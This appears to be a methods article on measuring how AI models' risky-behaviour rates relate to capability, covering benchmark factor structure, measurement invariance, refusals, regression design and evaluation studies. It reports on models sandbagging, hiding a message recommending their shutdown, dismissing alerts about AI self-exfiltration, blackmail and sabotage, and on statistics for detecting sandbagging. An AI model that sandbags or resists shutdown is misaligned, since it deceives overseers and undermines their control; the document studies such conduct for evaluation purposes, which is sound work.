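This is high for a model that does better on the first factor than its score on the second would predict. It is only weakly related to how good the model is overall, since its squared correlation with the sum of the two factors is $(1-\rho)/2$, or 15% when $\rho$ is 0.7. With three factors that all correlate at 0.7, the figure is about 6%. Zhu's 11% lies between these two values.

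Using all three scores together avoids the problem, because a regression can recombine them and recover the shared part. That is why three factors can explain 81% when the first explains 11%. A single factor can't be rotated, so refitting with one would test this explanation. Until someone does that, the 11% is weak evidence against a general factor. Researchers who want one capability score should extract one factor or take an average, rather than extract several factors, rotate them and use the first.

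### Release date and model size behind the factor

A dominant factor may only reflect that newer and larger models are better at everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variance in the first factor (an $R^2$ of 0.505). When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so its size is very uncertain. With one row per model instead of one per reasoning setting, the drop was 24.1 points.

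Kearns similarly removed the effect of model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of short language and reasoning tasks, this lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34 out of 19, so a strong common pattern remained.

Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. In the simplest analysis, one factor accounts for 72% of the shared variance. In Kearns's preferred version, which adds a size term and converts the scores to log-odds, the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14%. But using the log-odds conversion without the size term gives 41%, 37% and 14%. The conversion alone was therefore enough to break up the dominant factor, and adding the size term barely changed the split.

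If larger models are better at everything because they are larger, then size is a cause of general capability, not a distortion of it. Controlling for size or date helps to show whether, among similar models, those that are better at one task are also better at others. But it would be a mistake to remove the effects of size or date from the capability score and treat what remains as capability, because that would discard much of the real progress.

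### Three explanations of the same correlations

Psychologists have argued about the meaning of a general factor for more than a century. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* recounts, Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. He proposed that one general ability, $g$, underlies all the scores. In human test batteries, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in scores.

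Spearman's account is the one-factor model, with $g$ as the factor. If every test has a loading of 0.8 on $g$, any two tests correlate at 0.64.

Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the same correlations can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on 64 of them at random. Any two tests will then share about 41 abilities, though no single ability affects every test. If each test's score is the sum of the abilities it draws on, the correlation between two tests is 41 divided by 64, which is again 0.64.

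Han van der Maas and colleagues offered a third explanation in 2006, which they called mutualism. Abilities start out unrelated, but each one helps the others to grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn history and reading history adds vocabulary. A simple version for three abilities is

$$x_1 = K_1 + \tfrac14(x_2+x_3)$$

with matching equations for $x_2$ and $x_3$. Here $x_1$ is the level an ability finally reaches and $K_1$ is the level it would reach alone. Solving the three equations gives

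$$x_1 = 1.2K_1+0.4K_2+0.4K_3$$

If the $K$ values are unrelated and equally spread, each ability has a variance of 1.76 and a covariance of 1.12 with each of the others. The correlation is 1.12 divided by 1.76, which is again 0.64.

With three tests, all three explanations produce a first component with 76% of the variance and no second factor. A factor analysis can't distinguish the explanations, because it uses only the correlations.

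Psychologists therefore distinguish two meanings of $g$. Psychometric $g$ is the first component itself, a statistical summary that nobody disputes. Psychological $g$ is a real capacity that causes the scores to correlate. Thomson and van der Maas accept psychometric $g$ but deny that such a capacity causes the correlations. Psychometric $g$ is like a price index, which measures a general rise in prices but doesn't make bread more expensive.

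The best-known evidence for $g$ doesn't show whether it is a single ability or a summary of many. General factors from different test batteries correlate at above 0.95, which suggests that they measure the same thing, but Thomson's account also predicts this because two large batteries will both draw on nearly all of the same small abilities. Scores on $g$ also predict job performance and success in education, but so would a good summary of many separate skills.

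With AI models, another possible source of correlation is the way companies build them. Companies intend each new model to beat the last one on known benchmarks, and many models learn from overlapping text. Skills could rise together because developers work on all of them.

### What happens when developers change their priorities

Epoch AI's essay describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each skill has to be developed separately, but developers work on many of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds.

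A regression of risky behaviour on capability also gives the same result in both worlds until a developer changes its priorities. Suppose the rate of one kind of sabotage depends only on coding skill and rises by one percentage point per coding point. Suppose also that the capability index is the average of coding, maths and writing scores, which have equal spreads and pairwise correlations of 0.64. Among existing models, the rate then rises by one percentage point per index point, whatever causes the correlations.

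A developer now concentrates on coding, and its next model gains 12 coding points. Its actual sabotage rate rises by 12 percentage points. The table shows what the regression line would predict.

| Source of the correlations | Gain in maths and in writing | Gain in the index | Predicted rise in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general ability (the deep world) | 12 | 12 | 12 points |
| Overlapping small abilities | 7.7 | 9.1 | 9.1 points |
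| Abilities that help one another | 4 | 6.7 | 6.7 points |
| Separate skills (the contingent world) | 0 | 4 | 4 points |

The row for overlapping abilities assumes that the developer improves everything coding draws on. The row for the deep world assumes that coding can improve only through the general ability. This is stricter than Spearman's account, in which each test score could also depend on something specific to that test.

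In the deep world, the old line still predicts the rise in sabotage, provided that safety training doesn't change. In the contingent world, it predicts only a third of the actual rise. An analyst might conclude that the developer's safety training had become worse, when in fact the new model is better at coding than expected from its index. If the developer had concentrated on writing instead, sabotage would not rise at all in the contingent world, but the line would still predict a rise of four points. The model would then look safer than expected, again for a reason unrelated to safety training.

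The evidence for one world over the other is limited. The second component in Epoch AI's data fits the contingent reading, since Anthropic has focused on coding agents and its models are not exceptional at advanced mathematics, but Epoch AI's author treats this as only slight evidence. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data seems a stronger sign, because they would have less need for such data if every improvement carried over to all other skills. It isn't conclusive, since training on specialised data could still improve other skills.

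Burnell and colleagues found a related pattern in older models. Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on next-word prediction (−0.50). The models also differ in size and developer, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of the training, but they are hard to reconcile with a single ability that moves every score in the same direction.

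Epoch AI suggests testing this more directly by finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether it correlates with general capability. The Raven's matrices result is a small step towards this, although developers may have trained on similar puzzles.

In the contingent world, a single index can still forecast well as long as developers keep improving everything at once, as they mostly have so far. The forecast then depends on developers' priorities as well as on capability. Testing the relevant skill too guards against a change in those priorities, and comparisons between developers need such a test anyway. For example, if Claude models carry out more agentic sabotage than their index predicts, and also do better than predicted on harmless agent tasks, greater skill may explain at least part of the extra sabotage.

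## Checking that scores mean the same thing for every model

A model can get a different score from an equally skilled one, for instance because it was trained on the test's format or refused some of the questions. Models with different skills can also get the same score. A regression on capability, however, assumes that a score of 60 represents the same capability whoever built the model. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and test for it when they give one questionnaire to people of different sexes, cultures or languages.

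### Three levels of invariance

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a formal definition from 1993. If $f$ is a model's ability, $X$ its score and $g$ its group, such as its developer or generation, the distribution of scores at a given ability must not depend on the group:

$$F(X \mid f, g) = F(X \mid f)$$

Researchers usually test weaker versions of this condition, one level at a time. They start from the factor model, with an intercept added:

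$$X_j = \alpha_j + \lambda_j f + e_j$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the loading of benchmark $j$, or how many points one unit of ability adds. The intercept $\alpha_j$ is the expected score of a model whose ability is zero.

| Level | What the groups share | What a study may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure | Which benchmarks measure which ability | Only whether the ability has the same make-up in each group |
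| Same loadings | Also the points that each unit of ability adds | Slopes, and differences between models within a group |
| Same intercepts | Also the expected score at each level of ability | Scores of models from different groups |

Suppose one developer's models score $50 + 10f$, where $f$ is ability, and their rate of risky behaviour rises by four percentage points per unit of ability. The slope of risky behaviour against test score is then 0.4 percentage points per test point. If a second developer's models gain only 5 test points per unit of ability, the loadings are unequal and the second slope is 0.8, even though behaviour changes with ability in the same way. If the second developer's models instead score $42 + 10f$, both slopes are 0.4, but these models score eight points lower than equally able models from the first developer. Fitting one line to several developers' models therefore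 requires all three levels of invariance.

### A ten-question example

Invariance can also fail on single questions, which psychologists call differential item functioning (DIF). Take two equally able models from different developers and a ten-question test on which the first model has a 50% chance of passing each question. Four of the questions are harder for the second developer's models by 0.8 units on the logistic scale. The second model's chance on each of those four is

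$$\frac{1}{1+e^{0.8}} \approx 31\%$$

Its expected score is (6 × 50% + 4 × 31%) ÷ 10, or about 42%. Making the test longer with the same mix of questions would not shrink the gap. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between two such models is only about two points, so an eight-point gap would look like a reliable finding.

Suppose two developers each have three models, and the two sets match in ability and behaviour. On a fair test, each set would score 40, 50 and 60, with rates of risky behaviour of 15%, 20% and 25%, which gives a slope of 0.5. If the test instead lowers the second developer's scores by eight points, to 32, 42 and 52, a regression line through all six models has a slope of 0.40. At equal scores, the second developer's models also appear to misbehave four percentage points more often, a difference due entirely to the test.

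The same eight-point penalty can also make the slope too steep. If the second developer's models are the stronger ones, with fair scores of 60, 70 and 80 against 30, 40 and 50 for the first developer's, the penalty raises the slope from 0.5 to 0.62.

A shift of 0.8 is not extreme. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 open models translated versions of a maths test and a knowledge test. They put the languages on one scale using the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages, then looked for shifts in the other questions. Relative to English, 48% of the maths questions and 32% of the knowledge questions shifted significantly. The average shifts were 1.14 units for maths and 1.50 for knowledge. These are differences between languages, not developers. They also partly cancel in a total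 score, because a translation can make a question easier or harder, whereas the shifts in the ten-question example all go the same way.

### Training for the test's format

The best-measured reason that scores can mean different things for different models is training on the test task, which means preparing a model for a kind of test without showing it the actual questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. With equal training compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 higher on the maths test GSM8K. When the researchers trained all the models on the same multiple-choice or maths exercises and tested them again, both gaps shrank to about half a point.

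Much of the gap between newer and older models on MMLU came from the question format. MMLU lists four lettered options and asks for a letter. An alternative method leaves out the list and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. With that method, the gap was below one point. ARC and HellaSwag normally use the alternative method, and newer models had almost no advantage on them. When the questions were rewritten with lettered options, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised answers should help in either format, so leaked questions are a less likely explanation for these gaps.

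A study that spans several generations of models could mistake the effect of practice with the test format for a change in behaviour. If risky behaviour rises with MMLU scores, that practice will make newer models look safer for their scores than older models of equal knowledge, as leaked questions would. Comparisons between developers can go wrong in the same way. Qwen 1.5 models looked better than Llama 2 and Pythia models before the extra training, but all three families followed similar trends after it.

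*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. It measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on pairs of models. Giving every model the same preparation raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76, so two typical benchmarks agreed on which model was better in 88% of pairs, up from 76%. After preparation, one component accounted for 86% of the variance in scores. Some of the extra dimensions found in benchmark scores may therefore reflect uneven preparation.

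Maths models show a similar pattern. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter maths model with versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. The further-trained versions led by 27 percentage points on average. Wang and Heckel then familiarised every model with the test, using one solved example and the models' own majority answers to the rest, and the average lead nearly vanished. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept an advantage, so not all of the reported gains came from familiarity.

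Giving every model the same training before testing can be the wrong correction for a study of risky behaviour, because it measures what a model could do after training, while the behaviour rate comes from the model as released. An agent that can't yet handle a task's format can't yet use that skill for sabotage. The extra training might also change the behaviour under study, and outsiders can rarely train closed models the same way as open ones. These experiments used mostly small or older open models, so the size of the effect among today's leading models is uncertain. Asking the same questions in two formats is a cheaper check that leaves the model unchanged.

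### Tools, reasoning effort and refusals

A search tool makes factual questions easier but may help little with logic puzzles. If only one of two models has the tool, the factual questions show DIF even if the models are identical. Reasoning effort can also cause DIF, since a longer attempt helps more on a hard proof than on simple recall. In Zhu's data, the first factor was stronger with only one reasoning setting per model, which suggests that the settings change a model's relative strengths as well as its overall level. A study should therefore match reasoning settings and give every model the same tools.

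Most graders mark a refusal as a wrong answer. A model that would get a share $p$ of the questions right but refuses a share $r$ of them at random scores

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,p$$

If a fifth of a science exam's questions sound hazardous and a model refuses half of those, $r$ is 10%. A model that knows 80% of the answers then scores 72%, again eight points below an equally knowledgeable model that refuses none.

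This error is a particular problem when the behaviour under study is compliance with harmful requests. If a developer trains its models to refuse readily, both their exam scores and their compliance rates fall. That moves its models towards the bottom left of the plot and adds an upward slope, so compliance appears to rise with capability more than it does.

Personality research offers some evidence on how often models refuse test questions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a refusal rate near 30% from earlier work that gave major models standard human questionnaires. Questions about a model's own feelings probably attract more refusals than physics questions, so this figure shouldn't be applied to exams. Researchers can count refusals directly and report accuracy on the answered questions alongside the overall score.

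### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also deliberately do worse on part of a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Its total score can look normal, but the pattern of its answers may not. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable that pattern is for a test-taker with the model's estimated ability.

Suppose a model of a certain ability has pass probabilities of 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% on four questions. One model passes the two easy questions and another passes the two hard ones, so both score 50%. The probability of the first pattern is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 40%. The probability of the second is 0.09%. The usual statistic, $l_z$, takes the logarithm of the pattern's probability, subtracts its expected value and divides by its standard deviation:

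$$l_z = \frac{\ell - E(\ell)}{SD(\ell)}, \qquad \ell = \sum_j \big[x_j \ln P_j + (1-x_j)\ln(1-P_j)\big]$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and $P_j$ is the pass probability. The ordinary pattern gets about +0.9 and the odd one about −4.8.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this statistic on HarmBench, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine models. It detected 80% to 100% of the runs in which a model altered its behaviour on only part of the test. It detected only 35% of the runs in which a model altered its behaviour throughout, because such a model looks like a genuine one with a different ability. Comparing the new ability estimate with an earlier one for the same model detected 84% of these runs, and the two checks together detected at least 94% of each kind of altered run.

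The changed behaviour in this experiment was extra caution on a safety test. A model that deliberately fails maths questions might leave a different pattern, and a model trained to avoid detection might leave none.

A flag is also weak evidence by itself. If one model in a study of 30 is sandbagging selectively, a 10% false-alarm rate gives about three false flags for each true one. Leaked questions can also produce odd patterns, since a model may pass a hard question it has memorised but fail easier ones. A flagged model needs retesting on new questions before anyone drops it from the regression.

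### Whether rankings survive

*Position* (Sühr and colleagues, 2025) argues against using human exams and personality tests to measure human-like traits in AI. Psychologists calibrate these tests on particular human populations, which don't include language models. A model still gets a score, but that score may not measure the trait it measures in people.

They also argue that researchers can't assume invariance across language models. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Raising a model's law score by 20 percentage points adds about 2.5 points to its overall score, while the same improvement in chemistry adds about 0.4. Training on law can therefore raise a model's average, but we wouldn't say it had made the model more intelligent in general. Since developers train on different material, models with equal averages may not have equal general ability.

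The main reply is that a benchmark can rank models well without measuring anything precisely. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests from scratch, accuracy changed but the models' ranking stayed nearly the same. Sühr and colleagues accept that rankings are useful but answer that this stability depends on the models having the same training data. This is true of many image classifiers but not of language models from competing companies.

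Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested this directly on language models. They looked for questions that favoured some of five model families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) after adjusting for ability on many dimensions. They then rescored the models on the half of each benchmark that depended least on family, keeping the same mix of subjects and difficulty. The new rankings agreed closely with the old ones (Kendall's tau of 0.90 to 0.95), and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between families reversed.

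The order of models that scored within one percentage point of each other was much less stable. For these near-tied pairs, when the two models came from different families, the table gives the share that changed order and the typical share when Zheng and Yang picked half the questions at random.

| Benchmark | Least family-dependent half | Random half |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
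| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Pairs of models from the same family also reversed order more often with the selected half of the questions than with random halves, by about 10 percentage points on the first four benchmarks, so family explains only part of the effect. No family gained consistently across benchmarks. Zheng and Yang don't treat the selected half as the fairer test, because some of the questions they removed may reflect real differences in skill.

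So the reply holds for a study of models that range from weak to strong, particularly if the study uses rank correlations. It doesn't justify a comparison of two developers' models that depends on their scores being within a point of each other.

### The same check on a refusal benchmark

The behaviour rate on the vertical axis must also mean the same thing for every model. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited HarmBench using 81 models' responses to 398 harmful prompts. In that paper, "ability" means the tendency to refuse, so the audit concerns the behaviour rate, not the capability measure.

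They sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by overall refusal ability and compared the two developers within each band, one prompt at a time. They simulated 5,000 datasets with no developer differences and used them to set a cutoff that made even one false flag among all the prompts unlikely. Thirteen prompts exceeded it, and 17 did in a second test that didn't use bands. The published results don't show which developer's models these prompts favour.

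Stewart and colleagues then matched the models on narrower abilities: refusing direct requests, refusing requests set in a longer context, and declining to reproduce copyrighted text. Only one prompt still exceeded the cutoff in the first test, and only two did in the second. A single total can hide differences that offset each other. For example, if one developer's models are stricter about copyright and the other's are stricter about direct requests, models with equal totals will differ on both kinds of prompt.

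This doesn't show that the developers' models behave alike. Stewart and colleagues warn that they estimate the narrower abilities from the same prompts they are testing, so the matching can hide a real difference between developers. With looser cutoffs, which allow a 5% chance of a false flag on each prompt, they flag 94 prompts under the single total and 50 under the three narrower abilities, while chance alone would produce about 20. The differences became smaller and harder to detect, but they probably didn't all disappear.

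DIF also differs from a gap in average behaviour. Open models refused less overall, passing 51% of the prompts against 78% for closed models, but no prompt exceeded the strict DIF cutoff once the two groups were matched.

### What 20 to 40 models allow

A study of this size can't formally test the three levels of invariance. With ten benchmarks, the test would have to estimate ten loadings, ten intercepts and ten error variances for each developer, but most developers have fewer than ten models in the sample.

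It can't check single questions either. Suppose two developers have 15 models each, and about half of each group passes a question. The standard error of the difference in log-odds is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{15}+\frac{4}{15}} \approx 0.73$$

The 0.8-unit shift from the ten-question example is barely larger than that. Even a researcher who tested only one question would need about 100 models per developer to detect it four times out of five. Finding no flagged questions in a small study is therefore not evidence of invariance.

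A set of questions chosen in advance is much easier to check. If 100 questions are 0.8 units harder for one developer's models, those models lose about 19 percentage points on the set. The researcher can subtract each model's score on the set from its score on the rest of the test and compare the developers' averages. If these differences have a standard deviation of 10 points among each developer's models, the standard error of the gap between two developers' averages is about 3.7 points with 15 models per developer, so a 19-point gap would be obvious. Good sets to check are questions that sound hazardous, questions that a search tool could answer, and questions in a format that one developer is known to train on.

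Experiments that retest the same model under different conditions need even fewer models. Sühr and colleagues point out that AI researchers can change a test and give it again to the same test-taker, which psychologists can seldom do cleanly. A researcher can ask each question with and without lettered answer options, with and without tools, and at two effort settings. If one developer's models gain ten points from a change and other developers' models gain two, scores aren't comparable across developers on at least one of the two versions of the test.

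Person-fit checks work on a single model if the question difficulties come from a larger sample of models. Estimates from only 20 to 40 models would be unreliable. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their much larger sample in two, the 25 AdvBench questions that best separated the models in one half separated those in the other half only 28% as well. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised the figure to 68%. They have released their fitted values for eight safety benchmarks, but a study needs similar values for its capability tests.

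Researchers should also confirm that the capability scores and the behaviour rates come from the same model, since a provider can start using the same name for a different model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues correctly identified 13 of 14 models by comparing their answers to 500 selected questions with answers on file.

Finally, a researcher can calculate how far off the scores would have to be for one model relative to another to explain a result. For example, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 have nearly the same knowledge score but differ by 80 percentage points in how often they avoid blackmail and leaks. If risky behaviour changes by half a percentage point per test point, explaining that difference would take an error of 160 points, which is more than the test's entire 100-point range.

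## Fitting the regression

The five-model example in the opening section fitted a line through one point per model. This shows the arithmetic, but it can't account for differences in the mix of scenarios each model went through, or for training methods shared by models from the same developer. A logistic regression on the individual episodes can account for both.

### The equation

Let $p_{ms}$ be the probability that model $m$, built by developer $d$, misbehaves in scenario $s$. Then

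$$\ln\frac{p_{ms}}{1-p_{ms}} = \alpha_s + \beta\,c_m + \delta_d + u_m, \qquad u_m \sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

The scenario term $\alpha_s$ is high for scenarios that provoke misbehaviour in most models. Leaving it out can make models appear to differ when they don't. In the data that Järviniemi and colleagues collected, GPT-5 misbehaved in 9% of its episodes and GPT-5.2 in 4%. But the scenario that provoked both models most made up 30% of GPT-5's episodes and only 12% of GPT-5.2's. If all 11 scenarios count equally, the rates are 2.7% and 2.5%.

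The slope $\beta$ is the quantity of interest, the change in log-odds per unit of the capability score $c_m$. The developer effect $\delta_d$ is the difference between one organisation's models and another's at the same measured capability.

The last term, $u_m$, is the model's own deviation from what its capability and developer predict. It is a random effect, so the regression assumes that the deviations come from a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$ instead of estimating each one freely. A free intercept for every model would make $\beta$ impossible to estimate, because each model has only one capability score and the intercepts could account for every difference between models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses free intercepts because it compares particular models to find which is best, not to estimate how models in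 general change with capability.

In lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the regression is one line:

```
glmer(risky ~ capability + developer + (1|scenario) + (1|model), family = binomial)
```

This version also treats the scenarios as random, but it assumes that capability has the same effect in every scenario, which is often doubtful. Replacing `(1|scenario)` with `(capability|scenario)` gives each scenario its own slope, and adding `(1|model:scenario)` allows for a model that behaves unusually in only one scenario. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a study of how well language models grade short answers, found that omitting such terms can lead to overconfident conclusions.

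### Why odds

An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change, and it equals $e^\beta$ for a one-unit increase in capability. An odds ratio of 1.5 moves a rate of 2% to about 3% (odds of 0.020 become 0.031) and a rate of 40% to 50% (odds of 0.67 become 1). Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios to differences in percentage points because going from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than going from 50% to 54%. They treat 1% to 2%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% as roughly equal steps because each roughly doubles the odds.

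But ten extra misbehaving episodes in every hundred do more damage than one, so a report should also give predicted rates of misbehaviour at a few levels of capability. These rates also depend on $\tau$. If a typical model misbehaves in 2% of episodes and $\tau$ is 1, the average rate across models is about 3%, because the worst models raise the average more than the best ones lower it.

### The sample is the models

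Extra episodes can't make up for a shortage of models. With $M$ models, $n$ episodes each, a typical rate of $p$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_c$ in capability, the standard error of the slope is roughly

$$SE(\beta) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + \dfrac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}}{M\,\sigma_c^2}}$$

Episodes reduce only the second part of the numerator. Suppose $\tau$ and $\sigma_c$ are both 1 and $p$ is 20%.

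| Design | Total episodes | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 20 models, 200 episodes each | 4,000 | 0.23 |
| 20 models, 10,000 episodes each | 200,000 | 0.22 |
| 80 models, 50 episodes each | 4,000 | 0.12 |

A regression without $u_m$ treats all 4,000 episodes in the top row as independent evidence about capability and gives a standard error of about 0.04. Even if capability had no effect, this regression would produce a "significant" slope about seven times in ten.

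Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, tested whether chatbots offer reassurance instead of the practical help a user asked for. Their main test of differences between four capability tiers includes a random effect for scenario but not for model, although there are only 18 models. They also report a rank correlation of −0.71 between this failure and Arena ratings across 15 models. This correlation counts each model once, and its 95% interval is about −0.90 to −0.30, so the trend is detectable even with 15 models.

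Most trends are weaker than that. Wang and colleagues calculated that, with the 18 models that completed all three of their main benchmarks, a correlation would have to be about 0.62 for their study to detect it four times out of five. With 40 models the figure is 0.43, and with 100 it is 0.28.

### Propensity Inference

The largest study of this kind is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi et al., April 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. It collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 environments and labelled 21% of them as "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning that the model acted against norms or people's intentions. In one environment, the model sorts a chief executive's messages and can hide one that recommends shutting the model down. In another, the model works as a security analyst and can dismiss an alert about an AI copying itself out of the company's systems.

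The study's main subject is what makes a given model misbehave more or less. Each environment has up to 12 factors that the researchers can switch independently. Six are strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing its own ends:

- whether the model has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people want
- whether the model faces a threat such as replacement
- whether anyone will review its actions
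- whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything
- whether its reasoning is private

The other six are instructions against misalignment, instructions about independence, instructions about how to reason, the amount of filler text, the date, and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning.

Every sample used a random combination of factors. A logistic regression estimated the effect of each factor, with a separate intercept for each pairing of model and environment. Those intercepts absorb every difference in overall rate between models, so the regression has no capability slope. It measures how much each factor moves a model away from its own baseline. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that such changes are more informative than absolute rates. A model may resist shutdown in one carefully built scenario because it has a goal of self-preservation, or because the scenario is good at producing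 odd behaviour. Rerunning the scenario without the threat helps distinguish these explanations.

To look for trends, they sorted the models into four capability groups by METR's time horizons. For models that METR had not measured, they used release date and the capabilities of other models from the same developer.

The headline measure is the strategic factors' share of what all 12 factors explain. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be the improvement in the regression's fit from adding the strategic factors, the non-strategic factors, or both:

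$$\text{strategic share} = \frac{A-B+C}{2C}$$

If the improvements are 300, 260 and 500, the share is 540 divided by 1,000, or 54%. The real shares averaged slightly above half, and most models fell between 30% and 70%. The shares showed no clear trend across the four groups, and a plot of individual models against the ECI showed no strong trend. That plot has only 17 models because the data on the other six were inconclusive.

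Stronger models reacted more to a conflict between their goal and what people wanted. This was the most consistent trend among the 12 factors, but much of it came from one environment, in which a user asks an assistant to email an objection to a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user to confirm before sending it, which may be sensible caution. After Järviniemi and colleagues removed the four environments where misbehaviour was most debatable, the effect of goal conflict in the two strongest groups shrank greatly.

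The amount of filler also seemed to matter more as capability rose. Looking at the models one by one gave a different explanation. More filler increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's, while Google's barely changed and OpenAI's were mixed. The four groups contain very different mixes of developers:

| Capability group | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
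| Weakest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Lower middle | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Upper middle | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Strongest | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The weakest group is made up of Meta's models and the strongest of Anthropic's, so any difference between those two developers will look like an effect of capability. The trend in goal conflict has the same weakness, since the largest effects were in the newest Claude models.

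The error bars for each group don't capture this problem. The regression assumes that a factor has the same effect on all five or six models in a group, so the bars apply only to those models, not to others of similar capability. Järviniemi and colleagues say they trust their results on individual models more than their results on trends. They suggest a better design, in which each model has its own sensitivity to each factor and the effect in each environment varies around that sensitivity. This design would need many more environments than they could build.

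### Release date and training compute

Capability rises over time, and so do many other things that might affect behaviour. Whether a regression should adjust for them depends on how they are connected. A simple version looks like this:

```
release date ──> training compute ──> capability ──> risky behaviour
     │                                                      ^
     └──────────> safety training ──────────────────────────┘
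```

A confounder is a common cause of the predictor and the outcome. Release date works as one here, because later models are more capable and have had newer safety training. If safety training improves every year, the estimated slope on capability will be too low. Adding release date to the regression removes some of this bias, but not all of it, because developers who release models in the same month may train them very differently.

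A mediator lies on the path between cause and effect. If the question is whether training with more compute makes models misbehave, capability is a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove the effect the study is looking for. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, which deals with brain scans, makes the general point that whether a variable is a confounder depends on the research question and can't be determined from the data.

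Training compute is a poor stand-in for capability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models. Compute accounted for 32% of the differences in score, and 47% remained unexplained even after they allowed for the developer and the release period. After the same adjustments, major developers' models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues could find only outside estimates of the compute used for large proprietary models.

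| Question | Release date | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| What rate will the next model have? | Leave out, if safety training keeps changing as it has | Leave out |
| Does one developer do better than rivals at equal capability? | Fit with and without | Leave out |
| Does capability itself raise the rate? | Include, as a stand-in for safety training | Leave out, unless it affects behaviour in some other way |
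| Does training with more compute raise the rate? | Include | Use as the predictor, and leave capability out |

Adjusting for release date makes the estimate of the capability slope less precise. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variance in the leading factor, and that much overlap increases the slope's standard error by about 40%. Recovering the lost precision would take twice as many models.

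### Error in the capability measure

The other cost of adjusting comes from measurement error. Random error in a capability score spreads the models out along the horizontal axis without changing their behaviour, which flattens the line. Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, give the standard formula, in which the slope shrinks by the score's reliability:

$$\text{measured slope} = \lambda \times \text{true slope}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{true variance} + \text{error variance}}$$

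With a reliability of 0.8, the estimated slope is 80% of the true slope. This is exact for a straight line and a good approximation for a logistic curve with a modest slope.

A reliability of 0.8 is realistic. The benchmarks in the *Safetywashing* battery had an average pairwise correlation of 0.675. If general capability is what such benchmarks share, the average of two of them has a reliability of about 0.81, and the average of twelve about 0.96. Error here includes both what is specific to each benchmark and chance variation from its selection of questions.

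Adding release date makes the shrinkage worse. Set the variance of the measured score at 1, with 0.8 true and 0.2 error. If release date explains half the variance, all of that half comes out of the true part, because date has nothing to do with random error. What remains is 0.3 true and 0.2 error, so the slope shrinks to 60% of its true size:

$$\lambda_{\text{adjusted}} = 1-\frac{1-\lambda}{1-R^2} = 1-\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.6$$

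Here $R^2$ is the share of the measured score's variance that the other predictors explain. If date and developer together explain 70%, the estimated slope is only a third of the true slope. So a slope that shrinks when a researcher adds controls may still reflect a real relationship.

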